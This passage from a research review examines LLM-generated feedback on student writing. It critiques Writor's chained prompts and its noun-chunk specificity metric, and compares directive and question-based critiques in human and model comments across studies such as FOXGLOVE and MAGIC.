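The audit's coders might have judged the final comment inappropriate, but they wouldn't have caught the false topic. They checked whether each topic matched a goal, and "lacks a thesis" matches a goal about thesis writing even if the essay has a thesis. A chain does let its designers read each stage's output and find where an error started, while with a single prompt they see only the finished comment.

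Praise doesn't go through the four stages. Writor generates it with one separate prompt.

### Longer comments with more nouns

For the comparison, Liu and colleagues wrote one prompt that asked for praise and critiques together and specified that the critiques should be non-directive and constructive. They ran ten texts three times each and reported 150 critiques and 90 items of praise. That is five critiques and three items of praise per run, so the totals are probably for each version. The paper calls the texts essays, but they were the samples offered in the expert review, and five of those were cover letters. Writor's last two prompts call every draft an "argumentative essay," including the cover letters.

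The table adds two rows to the published results that divide the average number of noun chunks by the average length. A noun chunk is a noun with the words attached to it, such as "the dream spaces."

| | Writor | Single prompt | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critiques** | | | | |
| Words | 36.67 | 24.96 | +46.9% | <0.0001 |
| Noun chunks | 10.32 | 5.92 | +74.3% | <0.0001 |
| Noun chunks per 100 words | 28.1 | 23.7 | +19% | not tested |
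| Sentiment | 0.25 | 0.21 | +14.8% | 0.16 |
| **Praise** | | | | |
| Words | 21.14 | 19.89 | +6.3% | 0.04 |
| Noun chunks | 6.88 | 5.72 | +20.2% | 0.001 |
| Noun chunks per 100 words | 32.5 | 28.8 | +13% | not tested |
| Sentiment | 0.42 | 0.28 | +51.9% | 0.0001 |

Most of the 74% gain in critique "specificity" comes from length. For the same number of words, Writor's critiques have only about 19% more noun chunks. The extra words may be useful if they explain the problem better, but they also give the student more to read. Five average critiques total 183 words from Writor and 125 from the single prompt.

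The remaining 19% doesn't show that the comments are more specific to the essay either. Here are two invented critiques of the ninth grader's paragraph about school start times:

- "Your argument needs stronger evidence, a clearer structure and smoother transitions between your main ideas."
- "Your brother missed his stop, but did his grades drop?"

The first comment, which would suit almost any essay, has five noun chunks in 15 words. The second makes sense only for this essay and has three in ten words. The generic comment therefore scores higher, both in total and, narrowly, per word.

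The Wharton critique has about sixteen noun chunks, counted by hand and excluding pronouns. Half of them, such as "a reader's perspective" and "your essay's focus," could appear in a comment on any essay. Another five are in the phrase about Paris that the student could copy. A model can therefore raise its specificity score by writing part of the student's thesis for her, which Writor is supposed to prevent.

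A noun count also can't detect a comment that is detailed but false, since such a comment can be full of nouns. In *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing* (2026), four English specialists compared comments by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, with tutors' comments on 56 drafts by Year 5 students, without knowing which were which. The codes for the specialists' remarks include "specific but wrong," for feedback that cites a misread or invented example, and "misleading praise," for compliments on features the draft doesn't have.

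Sentiment is an automatic score for how positive the wording is. Liu and colleagues describe the higher-scoring praise as more encouraging, which may be true of its tone. But "Great work! You're a really engaging writer" is about as positive as a comment can get, and it doesn't mention anything the student did. Praise for using the brother's bedtime to answer a skeptical reader would probably score lower, because most of its words are neutral and "tired" is slightly negative. Praise can also be just as positive when it describes something that isn't in the essay.

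The thirty experts who reviewed Writor rated specificity lowest of the six qualities they scored. They didn't see the single prompt's comments and might have rated those even lower. Still, the measure that showed a 74% improvement in specificity probably wasn't measuring what the experts meant by it.

### Separating the effect of the stages

Liu and colleagues report rubric results only for Writor, so there is no evidence that the chain's critiques are more appropriate or less directive than the single prompt's. They could have tested this by applying their twelve-question rubric to the single prompt's comments. But all 60 of Writor's audited critiques passed the questions on appropriateness and directiveness. If the single prompt's critiques also all passed, the coders might need a stricter definition of directive feedback to find a difference.

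Even if one version did better on the rubric, it would be hard to say why, because three things changed together:

- **The number of requests.** Writor used four for critiques and one for praise, and the baseline used one for everything.
- **The instructions.** Writor's chain makes the model choose a feedback type for each sentence and then follow it, while the baseline asked in general terms for non-directive, constructive critiques.
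- **The separation of praise.** The baseline had to fit praise and critiques into one response. This alone could have shortened the critiques, if the model tends to keep its whole response to a certain length.

An experiment could change these one at a time:

| Version | Requests for critiques | Instructions for critiques | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Baseline's | Same response |
| B | One | Baseline's | Separate request |
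| C | One | All of Writor's, with topics, sentences and feedback types written out before the comments | Separate request |
| D | Four | All of Writor's | Separate request |

The difference between A and B would show the effect of separating praise, and the difference between B and C would show the effect of the instructions. C and D would differ only in whether the model does the work in one response or four, so comparing them would show the effect of staging. All four versions should use the same model and return the same number of critiques, since a limit on the number may change which issues a model raises. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues vary this limit in their prompts. A fifth version that writes its comments in one request and revises them in three more would show whether Writor's stages are better than using the same number of requests for revision.

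Coders who don't know which version wrote each comment would then apply the stricter rubric. Suppose 20% of version C's critiques are directive, compared with 10% of version D's. With one critique per essay from each version, the researchers would need roughly 200 essays for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more than the ten texts in the Writor comparison.

The researchers could also plant errors in stage 1 and count how often the final comment repeats them. For example, they might replace a correct topic with a false one, such as the claim that an essay lacks a counterargument when it has one. If the final comment nearly always repeats the error, a fifth stage that checks each critique against the essay may be worth adding.

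### Scoring the essay before commenting on it

An older staged approach scores the essay first, in the hope that identifying its weaknesses will help a model write more useful criticism.

Han, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-as-a-tutor in EFL Writing Education*, tested this with gpt-3.5-turbo on essays by students learning English as a foreign language (EFL). Twenty-one English education experts rated the model's feedback from an ordinary prompt 5.93 out of 7 for positiveness but only 3.41 for helpfulness. The researchers then used a separate essay-scoring model to grade each essay on content, organization and language, and added the scores to the prompt. The two prompts were otherwise almost identical, so this comparison isolates the effect of one added stage much better than Writor's does.

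The experts preferred the score-based feedback 74.38% of the time and the ordinary feedback 12.50% of the time, with no preference in the rest. They found the score-based feedback more accurate, relevant and helpful. It was also shorter, at 70 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 79, so an extra stage doesn't have to make comments longer. The experts didn't agree closely on individual cases, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.22.

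The score-based feedback was also more negative and more direct. Han and colleagues counted this as a success because earlier research and their own interviews suggested that EFL learners want direct criticism, but a writing center tutor might call it a failure. An added stage can make feedback more or less directive, depending on what information it supplies.

Stahl, Biermann and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, found no such benefit. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, on essays by students in grades 7 to 10. Some prompts asked only for feedback. Others also asked for a score, either before or after the feedback, or for step-by-step analysis. Two models, one of them Mistral itself, then rated the feedback for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Mistral's ratings were 8.96 for feedback-only prompts, 8.27 for feedback-first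 and 8.04 for score-first.

Twelve people also rated 24 of the comments on a seven-point scale. They gave the feedback-only comments 6.08 for overall helpfulness, about a point more than comments from two kinds of prompt that asked for a score after the feedback. This sample contained no score-first comments, so the evidence against scoring first comes only from the models' ratings. Mistral's ratings correlated reasonably well with the human ratings, at 0.61, but the other model's didn't correlate at all. Stahl and colleagues concluded that scoring had little effect on the feedback.

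The two results are compatible if new information is what matters. In the Korean experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo received scores from a specialized model that may have judged the essays better than gpt-3.5-turbo could. Mistral had only its own scores. Writor resembles the Mistral case because GPT-4.1-mini builds on its own earlier answers and receives no independent assessment of the essay.

In Stahl and colleagues' experiments, models generally scored essays slightly better when the prompt asked for some kind of feedback first. *FeedEval* reports the opposite for Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with about eight billion parameters, which scored essays more accurately when trained to give the score first. Both results concern scoring accuracy, and the best order for scoring may not be the best order for feedback.

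*Leveraging prompt-based LLMs for automated scoring and feedback generation in higher education* (2026) comes closest to testing staging directly. It compares asking GPT-4o for a score and feedback in one prompt with asking for them in two consecutive prompts, and it also varies the order, using postgraduate students' answers to open-ended assessments. Feedback requested before scoring encouraged the learner's autonomy, while feedback requested after scoring emphasized the connection between student and teacher. These qualities are closer to the concerns of writing centers than a noun count is. The result also suggests that a tool meant to leave decisions to the student should prompt the model for comments before any score.

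### Longer chains and stronger models

More recent systems use longer chains, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From First Draft to Final Insight*, had GPT-4o write feedback, evaluate it against a rubric and then rewrite it. They wanted every comment to contain a critique, a strength, something to act on and encouragement for the student to take charge. The share of comments with all four elements rose from an average of 27.72% to 98.49%.

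That is a large improvement on the rubric, but the second draft benefited from suggestions based on the same rubric later used to grade it. Telling the model about the criteria at the start was much less effective. When the first prompt included the framework behind the rubric, 21% of comments had all four parts, rising to 63% when the model also retrieved course slides and reasoned step by step. So the checking stage did help the model follow instructions.

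Whether students got better feedback is less certain. The comments were on 208 quiz answers from a graduate course, 152 of them to multiple-choice questions. A correct multiple-choice answer may leave nothing to criticize, yet at least 99% of the rewritten comments included a critique. For essays, a checking stage like this could make a model invent a weakness in a good paragraph. The one clear gain was in accuracy. After rewriting, the feedback was right about whether students' answers were correct 95–98% of the time, up from 82–93%.

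In *MAGIC*, Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a single prompt with a system of six model instances on 48 practice essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Five instances comment on different aspects of an essay, such as organization or grammar, and the sixth combines their comments. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged whether each model's feedback was better than the human commentary published with the essay. The table shows how often the model's feedback was judged better, first with the single prompt and then with the MAGIC system.

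| Model | Highlighting weaknesses | Highlighting strengths | Overall helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 58% → 80% | 67% → 53% | 92% → 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% → 77% | 60% → 44% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 17% | 43% → 25% | 57% → 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% → 26% | 25% → 9% | 42% → 61% |

All four models got worse at highlighting strengths. One likely reason is that specialist models assigned to separate aspects of an essay find more faults, which leave less room for praise when the last model combines their feedback. If so, it makes sense for Writor to generate praise separately, and doing so may matter more than using four stages for critiques.

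Like Writor's chain, MAGIC made feedback longer. With Gemma 3 12B, the average rose from 181 words to 238. Some of MAGIC's apparent advantage may come from a bias toward longer answers in o4-mini's judgments, which no human raters checked. The combined feedback also tended to refer to the other model instances as expert graders, which would puzzle a student who didn't know about them.

These results don't settle whether stronger models need staging less. When o4-mini compared each model's two versions directly, Gemma 3 12B did better with MAGIC 78% of the time, while the larger Gemma 3 27B did the same or worse with it. But the larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, did better with MAGIC, while the 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to ability, and all four models are now old.

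A newer model still gained a little from a chain when it scored essays. In *Specialists or Generalists?*, Idowu and Almasoud (2026) had GPT-5.1 score 450 essays by students in grades 6 to 10. One version scored each essay in a single request. The other used three specialists, for content, structure and language, and a "chairman" that set the final score. The chain raised agreement with human graders from 0.717 to 0.745 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It took four requests per essay and cost four times as much. Adding twelve graded example essays to the prompt had raised the single-request version's kappa from 0.566 to 0.717, about five times the gain from the chain.

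The chain's gain came mainly from weak essays. Of the 30 essays that humans had scored 1 out of 6, the chain scored 22 correctly, while the single request scored 14 correctly. Idowu and Almasoud attribute this to a rule that the final score must be 1 if any specialist gives a 1. A similar rule caps the score when a specialist gives a 2, so one specialist's mistake can lower a good essay's score. Writor's chain has the same weakness, since a false topic at stage 1 can become a confident comment at stage 4.

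The study's result with examples suggests a simpler experiment for Writor, although the study didn't evaluate feedback. Adding a few good non-directive critiques to the single prompt would test whether the chain still does better. The chain makes four requests in sequence, so students wait longer for its critiques. Many newer models work through intermediate steps before answering a single prompt, which may give them some of the benefit of a chain without the extra requests. Running versions C and D of the proposed experiment on one of these models would show whether separate stages still improve the comments.

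## Questions and instructions: how teachers and models phrase critiques

Writor's prompt requires every critique to end with an open-ended question, on the theory that questions leave more of the thinking to the student. Studies disagree about whether models or people take this approach more often. In one, expert teachers drew students into a dialogue while models corrected their sentences. In another, by the tutoring company Paper, AI comments were inquiry-based about twice as often as human ones. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared models with different groups of people and counted different things.

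### Twelve expert teachers

Mah, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, compared model feedback on student writing with feedback from 12 expert teachers. They looked for dialogic feedback, which is written like one side of a conversation, on the assumption that the student has something to say back. They compared the feedback on cognitive, social and structural dimensions, nearly the same three that Min Yang and David Carless used in their "feedback triangle" of 2013. In the triangle, the cognitive dimension covers what the feedback is about and what thinking it calls for, the social dimension covers how teacher and student relate to each other, and the structural dimension covers how the feedback is organized, including when it arrives and whether the student can respond.

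The difference is easiest to see on a particular passage. This one is invented:

> The city should turn the parking lot behind the library into a skate park. Kids already skate on the library steps, and the librarian yells at them. Some neighbors say a skate park would be loud. They are wrong because skating is good exercise.

The critique "Change 'They are wrong' to 'This concern is misplaced'" makes one sentence more polite but doesn't address the bigger problem, that exercise has nothing to do with noise. The critique "You could answer the neighbors or leave them out. Who are you trying to convince?" is about the whole argument and lets the student decide what goes in it.

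Mah and colleagues found that the models mostly corrected at the sentence level and treated students as novices who needed remediation, while the teachers commented at several levels and treated students as writers with choices to make.

*Developing Language Models for Power-Affirming Writing Feedback* (Tan, Mah and colleagues, 2024), a poster by largely the same team, gives some real examples. It also describes 12 interviews, probably the ones behind the 2025 paper, in which alumni of two Stanford teaching programs thought aloud while commenting on literary analyses and narratives by middle and high school students. Separately, 18 teachers commented on 300 essays and ChatGPT commented on 60. Two doctoral students with experience teaching English then judged how "power-affirming" the comments were. A power-affirming comment treats the student as an author, uses her own words and pushes her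 to consider other perspectives. At the opposite end of the scale, the teacher is the authority and uses technical terms without explaining them.

One teacher praised a student's inference about a character and asked for "more reasons that she might be embarrassed by her family's Christmas," building on interpretation the student had already done. Another teacher wrote, "'I' is your pronoun you are important make sure you capitalize." This is a sentence-level correction, phrased as an order with only one right response, but Mah and colleagues still used it as an example of what expert teachers do and models don't. So a teacher can correct students without treating them as novices, even though they found the two together in the models' feedback.

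Tan and colleagues add that power-affirming feedback is uncommon even among expert teachers, so the 2025 paper is best read as a description of what very good teachers sometimes do and the models didn't. It can't show how often ordinary teachers do it. Teachers thinking aloud for researchers may also take more care than they would near the end of a large stack of grading.

The models' focus on sentences doesn't seem to be universal either. *Generative AI vs. teachers* (Yu and Xie, 2025) compared feedback from teachers and ChatGPT on 240 pieces by inexperienced EFL writers. ChatGPT gave more feedback about meaning, and of higher quality, than teacher feedback did. This counts against only half of what Mah and colleagues found, because feedback about meaning can still be directive. For example, "Add a paragraph about noise" is about meaning, but it leaves the student no more choice than a spelling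 correction does.

### The Paper study

In the Paper study, 56.1% of the AI comments were inquiry-based, compared with 27.4% of the human comments. Only 0.4% of the AI comments offered encouragement, compared with 18.9% of the human ones.

The company Paper sells tutoring and writing feedback to schools, so it has a financial interest in showing that software can do some of its tutors' work. Its numbers may still be accurate, and the one on encouragement is unfavorable to the AI. But the result depends on how the company prompted the model, how it defined "inquiry-based" and which human comments it used. Any of these could explain why the result conflicts with the findings of Mah and colleagues.

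The simplest explanation is the prompt, since a designer can get a model to ask questions by adding one line to it. If the human tutors had no such instruction, the comparison is between a model told to ask questions and people who were just trying to help with an essay.

Prompting may also change the form of a comment more easily than its attitude to the student. When Tan and colleagues tried better prompts, the average power-affirming score rose modestly, but the best scores didn't improve. Further training Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on teachers' comments did raise the best scores. Current models follow instructions far better, so prompting alone may now raise them too. Still, a model could ask as many questions as Paper's did, but few that an expert teacher would admire.

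The coding could exaggerate the gap if every comment got exactly one label, because a human comment labeled encouraging could not also count as inquiry-based, even if it contained a good question. Leaving out the encouraging comments raises the human share of inquiry-based comments from 27.4% to 33.8% and the AI share from 56.1% to 56.3%. This shrinks the gap from 28.7 points to 22.5, so single labels could explain some of the gap but not most of it.

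The other way depends on how tutors and models divide their feedback into comments. Suppose a tutor leaves three short notes on the skate park passage: "Nice detail about the steps," "You've switched from noise to exercise," and "What would the neighbors say?" If a coder labels any comment containing a question as inquiry-based, one in three of the tutor's comments is inquiry-based. If a model puts the same three sentences into a single comment, 100% of its comments are.

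The human sample probably matters at least as much. The teachers in the 2025 paper were chosen for their expertise, while a tutoring company's reviewers have to get through many essays. If power-affirming comments are rare even among experts, it isn't surprising that only about a quarter of the human comments in the Paper study were inquiry-based.

Differences in the prompts and in the people studied seem sufficient to explain the conflict. Both results can be true if a model with the right prompt asks more questions than typical tutors, and the best teachers ask questions that draw more out of the student. A direct test would have both groups of people and the prompted model give feedback on the same essays.

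### Five comments on the skate park passage

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOXGLOVE*, found the opposite pattern from Paper's count, with 0.85 question marks per 100 words in instructors' comments and 0.23 in comments by four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But question marks are a poor measure of non-directiveness. The five invented comments below all address the switch from noise to exercise. They are ordered from most to least directive, by how much of the revision each one decides for the student.

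| Comment | Question mark? | What it settles about the revision | Clear next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Replace your last sentence with: 'The lot is next to a busy road, so nobody would notice the noise.'" | No | The exact words | Yes |
| "Couldn't you say that the kids on the library steps are already making that noise?" | Yes | The argument to use | Yes |
| "Answer the neighbors' point about noise instead of talking about exercise." | No | The topic to address | Yes |
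| "What might a neighbor who's worried about noise say to your last sentence?" | Yes | Which sentence to reconsider | Partly |
| "I was still thinking about the noise when you got to exercise." | No | Nothing | No |

Someone who classified comments by their question marks would call "Couldn't you say…" non-directive, although it gives the student the best available argument and most of the words she needs to make it. The reader's remark about still thinking of the noise would count as directive, even though it contains no request. After reading that remark, the student could answer the neighbors, drop them, move the point about exercise, or decide that this reader is too fussy.

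In the table, the blunt instruction to answer the neighbors counts as less directive than the polite question about the library steps, because the student still has to think of an answer. Straub and Lunsford would probably reverse the two, because a leading question sounds less controlling than a command. Their order may be a better guide to how a comment feels, but the table's order is better for estimating how much thinking is left to the student. Han and colleagues avoided one version of this confusion by having feedback on EFL essays rated on separate scales for politeness and directness, and "Couldn't you say…" would score high on both.

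The order of the last two comments is debatable. The question about a worried neighbor leaves the student to discover what's wrong with her sentence, while the reader's remark more or less identifies the problem. The remark comes last because directiveness means prescribing changes, and the remark doesn't prescribe any. A student might disagree if the reader also grades her.

With only two categories, a coder has to sort every comment in the table as directive or non-directive. If prescribing any change counts as directive, the first three comments are directive and the other two, or 40%, are non-directive. A coder who counts only exact fixes as directive, and is as lenient as the Writor coders were with the Edith Wharton critique, could also classify the instruction to answer the neighbors as non-directive, raising the share to 60%. The difference of 20 percentage points comes entirely from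 the definition, so a percentage of non-directive comments means little unless the researchers also publish examples of borderline comments.

### When a question isn't enough

This section has so far assumed that less directive feedback is better, but some writing center specialists disagree. In *A Critique of Pure Tutoring* (1995), Linda Shamoon and Deborah Burns argued that the hands-off approach had become an orthodoxy. They pointed to music master classes, in which an expert shows a student how to play a passage and the student then tries it. They thought a writer can learn things by watching an expert that she might never discover by answering questions.

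Questions work best when the student already has the knowledge they are meant to bring out. "What might a worried neighbor say?" helps a student who knows that a rebuttal should answer the objection. A student who thinks a persuasive essay is a list of reasons needs someone to explain what a rebuttal is for. Without that explanation, she may correctly answer that the neighbor would say skating is loud, but leave her sentence unchanged.

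The problem is often worse for second-language writers. A native speaker who writes "kids skate on steps of library" will probably hear the missing "the" if a tutor asks her to read the sentence aloud. Someone still learning how English uses articles may hear nothing wrong, and reflection won't supply the rule. Polite questions can also mislead. A learner may take "Couldn't you say…?" as a question about whether she could, decide that she could, and leave the sentence unchanged.

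Hinting at a critique through a question may also be unfair. Students who have had years of this kind of teaching can often guess the answer that the teacher has in mind but hasn't shared. Others can't, and they may find the hint as opaque as the unexplained jargon that Tan and colleagues put at the bottom of their scale.

The EFL learners in Han and colleagues' study preferred direct criticism, which gives the critics some support. Experts' opinions may also be a poor guide to what works for learners. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* reports on a university EFL class in which nearly 2,000 students received AI feedback on language errors, with over 20,000 drafts collected. Experienced teachers' ratings of the feedback aligned poorly with the students' responses. This suggests that a writing expert's approval of a question isn't enough to show that a beginner can use it, though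 the study was about corrections and doesn't show that these students would have done badly with questions.

Defenders of non-directive tutoring can accept most of this and still object to telling students what to write, because explaining a convention is different from making a decision for the writer. A tutor who says "A rebuttal usually answers the objection it mentions" gives a novice the rule she was missing, but she still has to work out what to say about noise. Articles and verb endings often involve no such decision, so a tutor may as well give the correct form and explain it.

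The music analogy is also weaker for written comments from software. In a master class, the student has to play the passage herself after the expert does. A student who is given the sentence about the busy road can paste it in without practicing, and she may not know whether the lot is next to a busy road. An expert's rewrite would be closer to a master class if it used a different passage and the student then had to revise her own. Writor's "Find Example" button works roughly like this because its invented examples are on a different topic.

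A tool also needs a way to tell which students need direct instruction, and relying on a label such as "English learner" is risky. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama 3 models comment on 600 eighth graders' persuasive essays. They then ran the same essays again with one added sentence about the student, such as that she was designated an English language learner. They looked for words that became more common and coded what those words did, including whether they were hedges, imperatives or other ways of addressing the student.

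Writing for The Learning Agency in June 2026, Mei Tan explains that labeling a student an English learner made models more likely to treat the same essay as unclear, error-prone and in need of correction. A fluent writer with this label could get a list of errors instead of questions about her argument. It would be safer for a tool to adjust its feedback to the student's writing or to her response to a first hint.

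On balance, the critics are right that non-directiveness shouldn't be a universal standard. It is a sensible default for comments on argument and meaning, where students have choices to make, but a poor one for rules they have never learned. The Writor audit applies the same test to every critique. A rubric could instead have raters identify the kind of problem a comment addresses before they judge how directive it is.

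### Non-directive but still usable

Even when a decision is the student's, she has to be able to act on the comment. Many rubrics therefore reward actionable feedback, which gives the student a next step she can carry out, and the education organization Learning Commons has an automated evaluator for it. The last column of the table shows that the three most directive comments all have a clear next step, while the least directive one has none. A model that learns to maximize actionability alone could therefore start writing students' sentences for them. If it learns only to avoid directing students, it could produce comments that they don't know how to use.

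The conflict is real but not total, because a next step can be something to think about or a choice to make. Here is another invented comment on the skate park passage:

"The neighbors complain about noise, and you answer with exercise. List two things you could say about noise, then decide whether either is strong enough to keep the neighbors in."

The student knows which part of the essay to work on and what to do first. The comment gives her no argument to copy, and she can still leave the neighbors out. It is directive about the process, because it prescribes making a list, but non-directive about the content. One yes-or-no code can't record both, so a rubric would work better with separate codes for whether a comment prescribes what to do and whether it prescribes what to say.

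Questions can also be actionable if they suit the student. Virostek's tenth graders revised after most of the questions they got, but their teacher had planned how to comment for each student. A model given only the draft has less information about the student. If its first question gets no useful response, it could explain the convention, then give a worked example on another topic, so that the student gets more direct help only when she needs it.

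## FOXGLOVE: instructors and four models comment on the same essays

Two studies compared feedback from teachers and models on the same essays and got opposite results. In 2024, experienced educators' feedback scored higher than ChatGPT's on four of five criteria. In June 2026, writing instructors rated comments by four newer models above those by other instructors on six of seven dimensions. The models were much better by then, but the studies also used different rubrics, and in the later study some of the models' advantage came from writing longer comments.

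### The 2024 comparison with ChatGPT

*Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024) used 200 essays by students in grades 6 to 12 in Southern California. The students had read four sources and then argued why the Montgomery bus boycott or the Delano grape strike succeeded. Sixteen educators, twelve of whom had taught writing for more than 15 years, had already commented on the essays for a larger project. The educators spent 20 to 25 minutes on each essay, counting three hours of training. The researchers then had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) comment on the same essays. They dropped two essays shorter than a sentence because ChatGPT gave no feedback on them.

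A coding team scored each set of feedback from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Educators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria-based | Refers to the standards for historical argument, such as claims and evidence | 3.40 | 3.64 |
| Clear directions | Shows where and how to improve, with examples | 3.65 | 3.27 |
| Accurate | Is correct about the essay | 4.55 | 4.00 |
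| Essential features | Picks what this student should work on next | 3.92 | 3.09 |
| Supportive tone | Affirms and suggests instead of commanding | 4.28 | 4.02 |

The biggest difference was in choosing what the student should work on next. ChatGPT's accuracy also fell as the essays got better, from 4.42 on the weakest to 3.31 on the strongest. In one essay, a student wrote that Rosa Parks handed out flyers. The educator suggested checking the source, because Jo Ann Robinson was probably the one who handed them out, while ChatGPT asked for more detail about Parks's flyers.

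Two of the criteria favor different degrees of directiveness. Feedback scores higher on supportive tone when it offers suggestions rather than commands, while the top score for clear directions goes to feedback that includes advice the student can use almost immediately. The educators' training even included a sentence starter for students to copy ("According to the [Source]…").

### The FOXGLOVE protocol

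FOXGLOVE is a collection of comments on 69 argumentative essays written by twelfth graders. It contains 696 comments by 14 trained writing instructors and 1,644 by four models. Two of the models, Qwen3-Next 80B and Llama 3.3 70B, are open, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Yifan Song and all four people who built Writor worked on FOXGLOVE.

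Liu and colleagues gave the instructors and the models nearly the same instructions. For each essay, the researchers randomly chose three goals that it had not fully achieved, according to ratings in the public essay collection they used. The five possible goals were position, claim, evidence, counterclaim and rebuttal. Each comment had to address one goal, explain the problem and why it matters, and suggest improvements without rewriting the student's text. Instructors and models attached these comments to whole sentences, ranked the three most urgent and added an overall comment on the essay. Two instructors commented on each essay, producing 138 sets of human feedback.

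The instructions also told both instructors and models to ignore grammar and spelling, so FOXGLOVE can't show whether newer models still concentrate on correcting sentences, as Mah and colleagues found with earlier ones. It also provides little evidence about praise, since every goal was something the essay hadn't fully achieved.

The models sometimes failed to quote the essay exactly. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Next still paraphrased a few passages after eight rounds of retries, so the researchers corrected those quotations by hand. A commenting tool with this problem could highlight the wrong sentence or nothing at all.

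### Where the comments landed

Instructors and models divided their comments among the five goals in very similar proportions. The comments they ranked among the three most urgent were also distributed similarly.

| Goal | All comments: instructors | All comments: models | Urgent comments: instructors | Urgent comments: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 21.7% | 19.8% | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Claim | 40.0% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 34.7% |
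| Evidence | 18.1% | 20.5% | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| Counterclaim | 14.5% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 16.5% |
| Rebuttal | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 7.2% |

Much of this similarity comes from the protocol, which gave both groups the same three goals for each essay. If everyone had written exactly one comment per goal, their distributions would have been identical. But models and instructors also gave similar amounts of extra attention to claims.

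The instructors and models agreed much less about which sentences to comment on. Comments overlapped in 17.0% of pairs by two instructors, 18.0% of pairs by an instructor and a model, and 19.2% of pairs by two models, so an instructor's comment was about as likely to overlap with a model's as with another instructor's.

The percentages are harder to interpret on their own, because perfect agreement wouldn't produce 100%. Suppose two instructors choose the same four passages and leave one comment on each. If every combination counts as a pair, only four of the 16 pairs overlap, or 25%. Two comments that each cover a tenth of an essay would also overlap about 21% of the time if they were placed at random. So the figures are useful for comparing the three kinds of pair, but they don't show how much any two readers agree.

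Even that comparison slightly favors the models, because they highlighted more text. Instructors highlighted 42.8% of an essay on average, while GPT-5.2 highlighted 88.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82.1%. (These averages may count a sentence twice if it has two comments.) Llama and Qwen were closer to the instructors, at 53.8% and 46.2%. When more than 80% of an essay is highlighted, the highlighting does little to help the student decide where to start.

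Instructors who attach comments to different parts of an essay don't always disagree. If an essay has no counterargument, for example, no sentence contains the problem, so one instructor might attach the comment to the thesis and another to the conclusion when both could be asking for the same paragraph.

The rankings were supposed to show what the student should fix first, but instructors and models disagreed on those too. Totals can match even when readers disagree about each essay, as when one reader ranks the thesis first on essay A and evidence first on essay B, and another does the reverse. The number of comments also affects what a ranking means. The top three ranks covered 92% of Qwen's sentence comments but only 48% of Claude's, so Claude had to be much more selective.

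The instructors also commented in very different ways. One averaged 8.2 comments per essay at 18.5 words each, while another averaged 4.5 comments at 42 words each. The highest average comment length was 62 words. "Human feedback" in FOXGLOVE is therefore an average of 14 different approaches, and a model could match it without resembling any one instructor. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for feedback on programming answers, where OpenAI's o1 scored higher on average than nine teaching assistants, but one of the assistants often wrote the best feedback.

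Disagreement among instructors is a problem for reference-based evaluation. In the SEFORA study by Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, for example, no model setup scored above 0.4 out of 1 for matching an instructor's feedback, but that score is hard to judge without knowing how well a second instructor would have matched the first.

Variation among teachers can come from careful choices about an essay or from inattention, but some of it seems to reflect a wider range of teaching. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* compared 3,021 comments by 61 teachers with comments by six models, including GPT-5.2. The models' comments were 27–50% more similar to each other in meaning than the teachers' were. After the researchers masked quotations and suggested wording, the difference grew to 48–59%, so some of the models' apparent variety came from the essays they were quoting. Commands appeared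 in 73% of the models' comments and 47% of the teachers'. The models in FOXGLOVE may therefore disagree about where to comment while still asking for much the same kind of revision.

### Long comments and few questions

In FOXGLOVE, the instructors' and models' comments differ most clearly in how they are written. The rows per essay and the number of questions per comment are calculated from the published averages.

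| | Instructors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 37.9 | 87.1 |
| Comments per essay | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Words of feedback per essay | 191 | 519 |
| Reading grade level | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| First-person pronouns per 100 words | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| Questions per 100 words | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Questions per comment | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Questions per essay | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The essays averaged about 2,200 characters, or perhaps 400 words, so a typical model's feedback would be longer than the average essay.

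The reading level comes from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses average sentence length and syllables per word. A score of 14.4 corresponds roughly to the second year of college, which is high for comments to twelfth graders. The formula doesn't measure whether an explanation makes sense, though, and a student who has studied rebuttals may have no trouble with a long word like "counterargument."

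Instructors asked more questions than the models, but the size of the gap depends on the unit. They asked 3.7 times as many per 100 words. The ratio falls to 1.6 per comment, because the models' comments are more than twice as long, and to about 1.4 per essay, because the models also left more comments. A student reading all the comments on an essay would find one or two questions either way, but the models' questions would be surrounded by far more explanation and advice.

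These conversions are approximate because the published rate is an average of the rates for individual comments. A ten-word comment with one question has a rate of 10 per 100 words, so a few comments that short can raise the instructors' average a lot. The true difference per comment may be even smaller.

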